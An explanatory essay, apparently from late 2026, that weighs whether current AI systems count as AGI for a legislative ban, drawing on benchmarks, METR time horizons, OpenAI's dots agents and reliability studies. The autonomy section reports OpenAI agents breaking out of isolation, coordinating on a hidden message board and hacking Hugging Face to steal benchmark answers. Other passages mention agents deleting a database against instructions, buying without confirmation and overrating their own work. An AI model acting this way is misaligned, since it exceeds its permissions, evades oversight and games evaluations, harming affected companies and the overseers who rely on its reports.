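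The concession also does not show that current agents lack autonomy. Aguirre's test does not depend on who starts a task, and an agent may work unsupervised for hours after a person types the first instruction. David Danks, one of the four, told Johnson that they see AI starting to "dramatically impact the world without being mediated through a human". He and his co-authors treat this as an urgent governance problem that has no bearing on whether the systems are intelligent.

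### What Brockman said and what he declined to say

Seven months after the *Nature* article, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, came close to the same conclusion. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, he told reporters that people looking back in a few years might date the creation of AGI to about this model. "For me personally, I do think we're there," he said, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

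Brockman would not declare on OpenAI's behalf that AGI had arrived. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026) quotes a report that, when asked whether the company was formally declaring AGI, he answered that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger. (OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft had once contained one.) He called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" instead. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that he also left readers to decide whether Astra qualifies.

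Now that the trigger is gone, OpenAI loses nothing by saying it has built AGI. But under a ban on AGI, a formal declaration would be close to a confession, and a prosecutor might quote even a personal remark made at a press briefing. Companies would presumably stop making such remarks, so a law could not rely on developers to announce that they had built AGI.

The reaction was mixed. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, a major partner of OpenAI, wrote that "AGI has arrived", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). OpenAI's own chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, said he was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

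Walsh is probably right about the eight-year-old. That one childish failure refutes the claim as he understood it, that Astra had matched all human cognitive capabilities. But Morris and colleagues and several of the bills refer only to most tasks, and a system could meet that definition despite the failure.

Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected that no definition of AGI is stable enough to judge Astra by. OpenAI has sometimes defined AGI as AI that is "generally smarter than humans", and she asked which humans that meant, smarter at what, and with which tools.

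### OpenAI's own definition

OpenAI's 2018 charter is more specific, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system must act on its own and do better than people, not just as well, at more than half of the work people are paid for. Morris and colleagues place this definition at their Virtuoso level, two steps above Competent.

Brockman did not argue that Astra meets this standard. According to Forlini, Brockman tied the "AGI era" to computer use, which means operating a computer through the screen as a person does. That skill lets an AI attempt a lot of office work, but it doesn't mean the AI does most of that work better than the people who do it now. Todd says that to meet the charter's definition, an AI would have to be a better hire than a person for almost any job, and in spring 2026 he thought this clearly had not happened.

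A statute that borrowed the charter's wording would have two problems. Rebecca Johnson points out that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. If nurses' pay doubled, physical care would make up more of the total value of work, and a model could drop below the threshold even though the model itself had not changed. Morris and colleagues add that an economic test seems to require a system to be in use, but a developer may hold back a system that could already do the work. They would judge a system by what it can do, whether or not anyone has deployed it, and a ban meant to apply before release should do the same.

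### Mathematics

Mathematics gives the best evidence that AI has passed human level in at least one field. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level problems, and had already helped solve long-standing open problems. AI systems have since solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

These proofs make part of the reply by Quattrociocchi and colleagues out of date. They dismissed AI solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős partly because some of those problems had stayed open through obscurity rather than difficulty. That objection does not apply to a famous conjecture that specialists have worked on for decades. The system succeeded where every human who tried had failed, so in this one field AI has arguably begun to reach the superhuman level that Chen and colleagues thought too demanding to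 require.

Performance on unfamiliar problems has improved as well. ARC-AGI-3 consists of abstract games without instructions, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares how many moves people and models need. The human baseline is the median for members of the public who completed the level, who were not selected for skill at puzzles. With a harness that let it keep its earlier reasoning, Astra needed fewer moves than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This is strong evidence that these models can do more than repeat what they have seen.

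ARC Prize still declined to call Astra AGI, explaining that the games have fixed rules and definite goals and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world. Mathematics also has definite goals, since a proof is either right or wrong, but most paid work depends on a client's judgment.

### Paid work

The Remote Labor Index measures that kind of work. According to Epoch AI, it consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, from architecture to video animation. The projects took professionals more than 6,000 hours and cost over $140,000 in total, an average of about 25 hours and a little under $600 each. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

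*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the test in October 2025, when the best agent scored 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, or about 38 projects. (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reported the result in July as 16.1%.) Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%.

The testers gave the agents good conditions. Each agent had a standard coding scaffold, a full desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs, and up to 24 hours to work. A second agent criticised each piece of work, and the first revised it until the critic approved it or the budget ran out. Even so, much of the output was poor. When a client wanted an engagement ring redrawn with a different stone, Fable 5 produced a handsome picture, but the prongs in the design were crude. GPT-5.5 used an image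 generator to fake an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model it delivered was a malformed block.

This result also gives a rough reading on the Competent level. A system exactly as good as the median professional should equal or beat a randomly chosen professional about half the time. A score of 15.8% is well short of that, and further short of the charter's standard, which demands better work than people's and not just equal work. Cost points the same way. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project, so a client who tried it on everything might spend

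$150 / 0.158 ≈ $950

for each usable result, more than the professionals charged on average. The true figure is lower, since the agent did not always spend its whole budget, but somebody would also have to sort the good work from the bad.

A regulator could not rely on another AI to do that sorting. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it on older models until its grades agreed with those of the human graders. But it gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, almost three times the human graders' figure. An AI judge needs the same computer skills that the agents lacked to open a 3D file and notice that the shape is wrong, so an official who relied on one could easily declare a model competent too early.

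The index probably understates what present systems can do. The newest model in these results is Fable 5, which came before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. The projects also lean towards design, audio and video, where models are weaker than in programming. But Brand and Burnham (2026) warn in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in this and similar tests are well defined and fairly self-contained. Even a high score would not show that AI could do a whole job, which includes finding out what the client wants.

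The trend matters more to a legislator than the level. The odds of success (successes divided by failures) went from 0.026 to 0.188 in about nine months, a factor of roughly seven. If they kept growing at that rate, they would reach 1, which means half of all projects, in about another seven and a half months:

9 × ln(1 / 0.188) / ln(0.188 / 0.026) ≈ 7.6 months

That would be around March 2027. A forecast from two data points is unreliable, and some of the gain came from better scaffolds. Still, if a bill in late 2026 set its threshold at "most" remote work, products that met it might be on sale before the regulator had hired its staff.

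### Todd's list of weaknesses

In spring 2026, Todd argued that models were not AGI because they did some things worse than almost all humans. Some of his examples are already out of date.

Todd wrote that models often failed at simple web navigation, but this no longer looks true of the best ones. Brockman says Astra often moves through web pages and forms at superhuman speed, and TechSpot reports that it finished tasks on OSWorld, a test of computer use, in around 40 minutes, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both claims come from OpenAI and are about speed, not accuracy. In the summer, before Astra came out, the Center for AI Safety still called computer use the agents' weakest skill. Todd's other example under this heading was piloting a drone, which these results don't test.

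The list also included novel research as an area where models were weaker than human experts. That claim is now plainly out of date in mathematics. It is much less certain whether it still holds in fields where an idea needs months of laboratory work.

Models have become better at learning from experience, though this may not be learning in the full sense. Todd thought they could not learn over periods longer than about a week. Brockman argues in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that it doesn't matter whether a memory is stored in the weights or in a file of notes, as long as the system adapts to its user. He says writing things down has worked better than almost anyone expected. He is surely right about an assistant that has to remember a client's preferences, but notes seem a poorer substitute for the skill a carpenter has after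 ten years and could not write down.

AI agents are still weak at assessing their own work. The Center for AI Safety added its critic because agents tended to overrate their work, and testers of GPT-6.2 Astra complained in November that it declared tasks finished too soon.

Todd also said models could not manage anything that took more than a couple of days. The evidence is ambiguous. Anthropic's models spent 30 hours on Fermat's Last Theorem, which is impressive but within Todd's limit. On the Remote Labor Index, agents did no worse on projects that had taken professionals longer, so length alone may not explain their failures. But those projects come with a complete brief, whereas decorating a bathroom can mean waiting a week for tiles, finding that they are the wrong ones and persuading the contractor to come back.

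The same goes for dealing with people who cheat. Todd's example was a model that runs a vending machine while customers try to scam it, and neither proving theorems nor playing abstract games tests for that skill. Leading a company, also on his list, would take this skill and nearly all the others. Aguirre counts leading a company as part of full AGI, and no evidence from mathematics or freelance work suggests that a present system could do it.

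## Autonomy: what it takes to act without oversight

Running a company takes autonomy as well as skill. The leading models of December 2026 almost certainly meet Aguirre's standards for generality and intelligence, so how his scheme classifies them depends on whether they are autonomous. People disagree about that partly because they mean different things by "autonomous".

### Ability, permission and goals

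When an airline owes a passenger a refund for a cancelled flight, an agent is autonomous in the sense of ability if it can find the booking, read the airline's rules, fill in the claim form and deal with a rejection, all without help. It is autonomous in the sense of permission if its owner lets it submit the claim without asking first. It would have goals of its own if it sought the money for a purpose nobody had given it.

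An agent can have one of these without the others. A new employee may be able to negotiate a contract but not be allowed to sign it. A trading bot may spend millions without anyone's approval, but it can only trade, and its programmers chose its objective.

People who say that present systems lack autonomy often mean that the systems lack goals. For example, Chen and colleagues conceded in *Nature* that models do not form independent goals, and Quattrociocchi and colleagues complained that models have no persistent ones. Others mean that the systems lack permission to act alone, as when a company promises that its agent will always ask before it spends money.

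In Appendix D of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre treats autonomy purely as an ability. A system has it if it can do many-step tasks or complex actions "without significant human oversight or intervention", or could easily be made to do so, regardless of who chose the task. A requirement for human approval counts against a system's autonomy only if it is hard to remove.

Aguirre left out the ability to choose goals, which one could argue is the most worrying kind of autonomy. A system that chose its own goals would be harder to predict than one that worked through a list of errands, and Aguirre expects superhuman AI to have its own goals. But an inspector can watch whether an agent finishes a job alone, while nobody has an agreed way to tell whether it has its own goals. An agent that carries out a criminal's instructions for three days without supervision is also dangerous enough to regulate,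 even if it didn't choose the goal.

### Measuring how long a task an agent can do

The best-known measurements of this ability come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of the tasks an AI completes half the time, measured by how long they take people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how this number is calculated from individual tasks.

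METR first pays skilled people to do the tasks, most of which involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. These people have about five years of relevant experience on average, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If three people finish in one, two and four hours, its length is (1 × 2 × 4)^(1/3) = 2 hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.

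It then puts the model in a scaffold and runs it six times on each task. Software scores the results, and reviewers look for runs in which the model passed by cheating.

Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. The curve is logistic, meaning that it falls in an S shape from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. The horizontal axis is the logarithm of task length, so going from one hour to two counts as the same distance as going from 10 hours to 20. One way to write the curve is

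P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where P(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a skilled person time t, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the fraction t / h is 1 and the chance is exactly one half. To find the 80% horizon, one looks for the length at which the curve passes through 80%, which requires (t / h)^b to equal 1/4.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, makes a good example. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives METR's results as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. In minutes, those two points give the steepness:

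b = ln 4 / ln(137 / 25) ≈ 0.815

With b known, the curve gives a prediction for any length. For a five-minute task, GPT-5's chance of success is about 94%. For a full working day of eight hours, it is

P(480) = 1 / (1 + (480 / 137)^0.815) ≈ 26%

GPT-5 could therefore sometimes do a day's work, but it succeeded four times out of five only on tasks under half an hour.

A 50% horizon is an average across tasks, so a model's chance of success on any one task can be much higher or lower. METR looked at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A manager who learned which tasks were in the first group could let GPT-5 do those without oversight.

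The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent can run. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Stringing short jobs together doesn't produce a long horizon either, because METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. A better example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

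### From two hours to a working week

By May 2026, models were becoming too capable for the tests to measure reliably. That month, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November and included much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task frontier models can handle doubles roughly every 3.6 months. From 2019 to 2025, it doubled about every seven months, according to METR's (2026) account of an earlier update.

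If a working week is 40 hours, Astra's horizon is about 17 times GPT-5's, and the two models came out 13 months apart. Two more doublings would take the horizon to 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. At the recent pace, that would happen around April 2027.

These numbers are less exact than they look. METR wrote in January that it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in its suite that were at least eight hours long, and had estimated the times for the rest. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with more realistic uncertainty about the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The true value for a measured horizon of 40 hours could then be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours.

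A second problem is the assumption that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption. Using 228 tasks and 26 AIs, he found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes and then climbs steadily. It is therefore much easier for a developer to raise an AI's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes is also uncertain, because it falls where the curve is nearly flat and a small change in the success rate greatly changes the estimate.

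### What the tasks leave out

METR is open about the limits of its measure. The tasks in its standard suite are self-contained and well specified, and a computer can score them. But most jobs involve other people, half-remembered conversations and results that nobody can score automatically. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when graders judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

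The people METR times also lack context, like a new hire or a freelancer who has never seen the project. A task that takes them two hours might take an experienced member of the team much less. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent can do what an experienced employee does in a day. The tasks come mostly from software, and METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all paid work.

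In the November update, METR tried to cover some of what was missing. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports two of the results, citing MIT Technology Review. METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. It also had models score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. Both tasks require judgment, which developers find hard to train because there is no quick way to check the answer.

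Records of real work at AI companies give shorter times still. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares figures from OpenAI and Google with what one would expect from METR's chart. For 1 September, he estimates the expected 80% horizon of the best models at 26.7 hours, using Epoch AI's index of model capabilities to extend METR's results. He puts this at 133 times the figure from inside OpenAI, so the real one is

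26.7 hours / 133 ≈ 0.2 hours

or 12 minutes. For Google, the same division gives about nine minutes.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the models. Naam had to convert one index into another to get his 26.7 hours, and he discusses the objection that some of the real tasks may have been impossible, which would make any worker look unreliable. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports another, more favorable result from OpenAI, whose agents complete 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, without human help. That still puts the 50% horizon on real research at under four hours, far short of a working week.

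The low figures are good evidence that a manager can't leave an agent unsupervised with a week of ordinary work. They are weaker evidence that agents lack autonomy in Aguirre's sense, because an agent that finishes a three-hour research job alone nearly half the time has already completed a task of many steps without intervention.

### Dots and the question of permission

OpenAI launched Dots, its personal agents, on 29 September 2026. A dot can browse the web, send email and buy things. According to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), it runs on GPT-6 Astra, has its own computer in the cloud, can work around the clock and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* mentions scheduling meetings, making travel arrangements and debugging computer systems among its uses.

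The first users were all Pro subscribers. Sam Altman told Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, that this was because dots need a lot of computing power and OpenAI hoped to learn how people would use them. On 2 December the company extended them to the cheaper Plus plan. A dot can now also sign in to websites with passwords the user has stored.

These agents don't always wait for a request. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks whether the shop matches lower prices, and starts a refund request "once you approve". In another, it keeps looking for customers as the user's business grows. These examples are advertisements and don't show how often a dot succeeds. But they suggest that one part of the *Nature* concession, that models do not act unprompted, is out of date. A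 person still has to create the dot and connect the accounts, but doesn't have to ask it to check the television's price.

The refund also shows the difference between ability and permission, because the dot does the research and then stops for approval. Purchases work similarly. OpenAI's *Release notes* (2026) explain that before a dot pays, the user reviews the seller, items, total and card, and then authorises the payment with a face scan or fingerprint. The dot never receives the real card number.

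These precautions are sensible and may prevent a lot of expensive mistakes, but they don't make the underlying model any less able to shop. If OpenAI removed the approval step, the same model could choose the same kettle and pay for it. Aguirre's phrase "can easily be made to" seems to cover this case, because otherwise any developer could escape the autonomy test by adding an approval button.

If people read what they approve, however, a dot with the approval button is safer than one without it, and a law that treats the two alike gives OpenAI no reason to keep the button. Aguirre's scheme partly addresses this by letting a developer cite the approval step as a control in its safety case. An outright ban would have no safety case, so the approval step would make no legal difference.

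### What happened in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems without permission. According to The Decoder, OpenAI reported that the agents acted on their own to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity benchmark.

Three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, then spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised shared message board. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) says roughly 700 agents were involved, while Axios reported that a thousand or more had escaped. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another,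 but by working together they did things none of them could have done alone.

In a separate incident the same month, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 acted against a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute said no harm resulted.

The agents at OpenAI clearly had the ability to act without oversight. They took complex actions against a real company over several days, and their developer took nearly two weeks to find out. This is a very clear example of what Aguirre's test describes. There were 700 agents rather than one, but they all ran on OpenAI's models, and Appendix D applies to a "system", which can surely include several copies working together.

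It is less clear whether the agents had goals of their own. OpenAI had given them the benchmark, so they did not invent the aim of doing well on it. But they chose to break into another company to achieve that aim, which nobody had asked them to do. A critic who reserves "autonomy" for systems that choose their final goals could say without contradiction that these agents had none. A ban that used this definition would not cover the incident that its supporters cite most often.

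METR has since asked AI companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones. It had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. The Decoder reports that METR wants the investigations to find the "motives" behind the misbehaviour and how training produced them. Ability is much easier to prove for now, but a future law might be able to use goals as a criterion if investigators learn to identify motives reliably.

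The table compares four systems on each meaning of autonomy.

| System | Can do long or complex tasks alone | May act without approval | Chooses its own goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading bot | Yes, but only trading | Yes | No |
| GPT-4 in a scaffold | Rarely | Depends on the scaffold | No |
| A dot | Often, for digital errands and software | For some actions, but not for purchases | Finds tasks that serve the user's interests |
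| OpenAI's agents in July 2026 | Yes | No, but they acted anyway | Chose their own means to an assigned goal |

### People still direct most of the work

The case against calling today's agents autonomous is strongest in ordinary office work. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system. OpenAI aims to build a fully fledged automated researcher by March 2028, which would also work under human supervision.

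People also step in during the work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The share may well be higher for all tasks of that length, since this figure covers only the successful ones. Someone who thinks agents lack autonomy could fairly call this significant human intervention.

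The answer depends partly on what the interventions were. Telling an agent which of two folders to use is much less help than finding the bug that stopped it, and the figure includes both. Aguirre also asks what a system is able to do, so if slightly under half of the successful tasks needed no intervention, the agent can do tasks of that length alone, though not dependably.

Long, open-ended work is a harder test. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two strongest by Epoch's index. Together with METR's results on judgment, this makes it unlikely that a current agent could take a vague assignment, work on it for a month and return with something its employer would accept.

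That would matter a great deal under S. 2938, the Senate bill that requires a system to work effectively for long stretches, in open-ended environments and towards broad objectives. A dot that looks for customers month after month has a broad objective and a fairly open environment. An assessor would probably want to see a year of results before deciding whether it works effectively, and Dots had been on sale for barely two months by early December.

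It matters much less under Appendix D, where even a trading bot with one precise objective passes the autonomy test.

### Appendix D applied to a current agent and to GPT-4

GPT-6.2 Astra, working in Codex, performs many-step tasks, since repairing a large program can involve hundreds of commands. The tasks are relevant to the real world because companies run the software afterwards. The only phrase in dispute is "without significant human oversight or intervention".

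Codex's automatic reviewer and OpenAI's monitors are software, so a defence lawyer could hardly cite them as human oversight. The lawyer could also point out that researchers often help when an agent gets stuck, but under Appendix D that would be decisive only if the agent always needed their help. The completed research tasks at OpenAI show that it doesn't.

On a plain reading, a current agent is therefore strong in autonomy. Combined with its generality and intelligence, that puts it in the tier for which Aguirre would require prior approval and a guaranteed limit on risk. Aguirre lists self-driving cars as a clear example of strong autonomy, which counts against a possible stricter reading of "significant" that would exclude any system people routinely check. That reading might also exclude self-driving cars whenever a company keeps staff on call to help them.

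By contrast, Aguirre names GPT-4 as a system that lacks strong autonomy. That is obviously right for the chat window, where the user took every action. It is harder to say whether someone could "easily" have made it autonomous in 2023. Hobbyists built scaffolds that were easy to write, but the agents still got stuck, so the weakness was in the model.

METR's trend gives a rough idea of how weak. GPT-4 came out about 29 months before GPT-5. With a doubling every seven months, that is a little over four doublings, so working back from GPT-5's horizon gives

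137 minutes / 2^(29 / 7) ≈ 8 minutes

A measurement could differ a good deal from this extrapolation. Still, a system that fails half the time on tasks that take a professional eight minutes needs human supervision for almost all useful work.

Language models became strongly autonomous somewhere between time horizons of 8 minutes and 40 hours, but Aguirre's wording is too vague to locate the threshold more precisely. GPT-5, at a little over two hours, could fall on either side. Legislators could write a definite threshold into the statute, such as 24 hours, but the measurements would still be uncertain. They could be off by a factor of 2.3, so a model that METR measured at 40 hours might really have a time horizon of 17 hours, and its developer would have good reason to challenge the result in court.

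## Reliability: whether frequent failure keeps a system outside a ban

GPT-6 Astra has a time horizon of about a working week, which means it fails half the time on tasks of that length. An employer would check everything done by a person with that record, and a worker who needs constant checking hasn't taken over much of the job. Some people therefore argue that present systems fall outside any sensible ban on AGI. They say a system that fails unpredictably is neither competent nor autonomous in the sense relevant to a ban, because nobody can safely leave it alone.

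The argument depends more on unpredictability than on the failure rate. If an agent always got invoices right and contracts wrong, its owner could let it handle the invoices without supervision. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* that current systems "perform extremely well until, often unexpectedly, they don't", and that they lack a sense of when to be unsure. A person's skill at one task is a fair guide to their skill at similar tasks, but an AI's is a much weaker guide. Mitchell cites experiments from 2025 in which models did substantially worse on simple arithmetic problems when researchers added an irrelevant detail, such as that some of the kiwis a boy had picked were small.

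Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but "an unacceptable autonomous system". A programmer can reject a coding assistant's bad suggestions, but nobody checks a refund before an unattended customer-service agent issues it.

### How small errors add up

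Suppose a job has n steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and a single failure ruins the job. The chance of finishing is then p^n. Aguirre uses this arithmetic in a footnote on why companies had not yet trusted general AI with complex actions. At 97% per step, a 20-step task succeeds only about half the time:

0.97^20 ≈ 54%

Aguirre argues that people must be more reliable than they seem, because they constantly do tasks with many steps. At a success rate of about 97% per step, a 200-step task would succeed about 0.2% of the time.

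Real work is more forgiving, because a worker can notice a mistake and fix it. If c is the chance that an agent notices and repairs a failed step, each step ends well with probability

p + (1 − p) × c

If an agent gets each step right 97% of the time and repairs 90% of its errors, its success rate per step rises to 99.7%. It then finishes 20-step jobs about 94% of the time and 200-step jobs about 55% of the time. Without repairs, it would have about the same chance of finishing a 20-step job as it now has of finishing a 200-step one.

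Agents are probably better at some tasks than others partly because some mistakes are easier to detect. A proof checker rejects a false step at once, which helps a model keep working on Fermat's Last Theorem for 30 hours, whereas a wrong assumption in a client's budget produces no error message. Detecting a mistake is also of little use if nobody can undo it. Rabanser and colleagues mention an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions not to, and an earlier OpenAI agent, Operator, that bought something without the user's confirmation.

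### Easy questions, asked more than once

Most benchmarks report how often a model succeeds on a single try. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google benchmark published in November, measured whether models keep getting easy questions right. One question is how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variations (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

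Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variations in a family, their average fell to 85.8%. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did best, at 92.4%.

Compounding alone could produce a drop of this size. A model that is right 97% of the time would get five independent questions in a row right

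0.97^5 ≈ 86%

of the time. The result is still awkward for anyone who wants to leave a model unattended, since an ordinary working day contains far more than five chances to misread something.

The exam also makes models look worse than they would on a random sample of easy questions. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five older models had got it wrong in four tries, and they looked for failures that would seem absurd to a person. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less on these than on text. An agent that works mainly with text and code would meet fewer of these problems. The questions allow only one reply, without tools, so they don't measure how well an agent recovers from a mistake.

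A different kind of unreliability appears when a model doesn't know the answer. It can admit this or guess, and a confident guess is hard for its user to spot. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent firm that tests models, measures this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly on which it guessed instead of declining:

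guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + refusals to answer)

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In late October, the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

Guessing too much is a different problem from knowing too little. GPT-6.2 Astra gave more correct answers than any model except Claude Fable 5.2. Suppose one model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and guesses wrong on 59% of the rest, while another answers only 500 correctly and guesses wrong on 4% of the rest. The first gives 236 wrong answers and the second gives 20. Many employers would sooner let the second work unsupervised with their files. The low guessing rates of some current models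 also show that developers can greatly reduce guessing, so a product that was outside a ban because it guessed too much might fall under the ban after its next update.

### Consistency has lagged behind accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues, who work at Princeton University, carried out the most detailed study of whether agents are becoming more dependable. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents did 165 general assistant tasks from a benchmark called GAIA, which involve browsing the web and handling files, and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. (τ-bench had 50 airline tasks, but 24 contained errors.)

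Each agent tried every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, made tools fail at random and asked the agents how confident they were.

They measured consistency separately from accuracy. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)^2

An agent that succeeds in all five attempts scores 1, and so does one that fails all five. An agent that succeeds in four scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04.

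Reliability improved much less than accuracy over the two years. The combined reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and how well an agent predicts its own success, rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents often failed at tasks they had already shown they could do. They coped well with broken tools but could fail when someone reworded a request, for example from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan". Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task.

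Recent models broke fewer rules than earlier ones, such as the rule against changing a booking without authority, and their stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate. But on the GAIA benchmark they were not noticeably better at telling which of their answers were wrong, which an agent must do to correct its own mistakes.

Agents may have become much more useful despite the slow rise in the score. An agent that always succeeds on half its tasks and always fails on the other half has perfect consistency but finishes only 50% of the work. One that succeeds four times out of five on every task scores 0.36 but finishes 80%. An owner who knows which half the first agent can do might still prefer it, but few owners know this in advance.

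The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, came out before GPT-6 Astra. Humanity's First Exam suggests better models may be closing the gap, at least on easy questions. GPT-6.2 Astra passed 92.4% of the families, while the weakest of the 12 models in the paper's main chart passed 18.6%. Nobody has yet shown the same for long jobs, and Hong found that neither GPT-6.2 Astra nor Claude Fable 5.2 met an employer's standard on real tasks.

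### What the definitions require

A developer claiming unreliability as a defence would find little support in the definitions. The summary by Sanders and Casar covers a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" capabilities matching people's across a broad range of tasks, but it doesn't specify how often the system has to succeed.

A great deal could depend on what "capabilities" means. The five best models on Humanity's First Exam each gave at least one right answer in every family. They therefore have all the abilities the exam tests if a capability is something a system can do at all, but even GPT-6.2 Astra lacks some of them if it is something a system can do every time. The first reading is closer to ordinary usage, since a basketball player who makes 80% of free throws is capable of making one. The definition also refers to human performance, and people sometimes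 miscount mugs too, so it would be unfair to demand perfection from a machine.

The bill's other definition involves reliability indirectly. In the summary, this definition covers AI with sufficient capabilities to "plan and execute" the disempowerment of humanity. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, uses the same two verbs to describe the clause in the bill itself, which also covers humanity's destruction. A system that usually goes wrong after 20 steps could write such a plan but could hardly carry it out.

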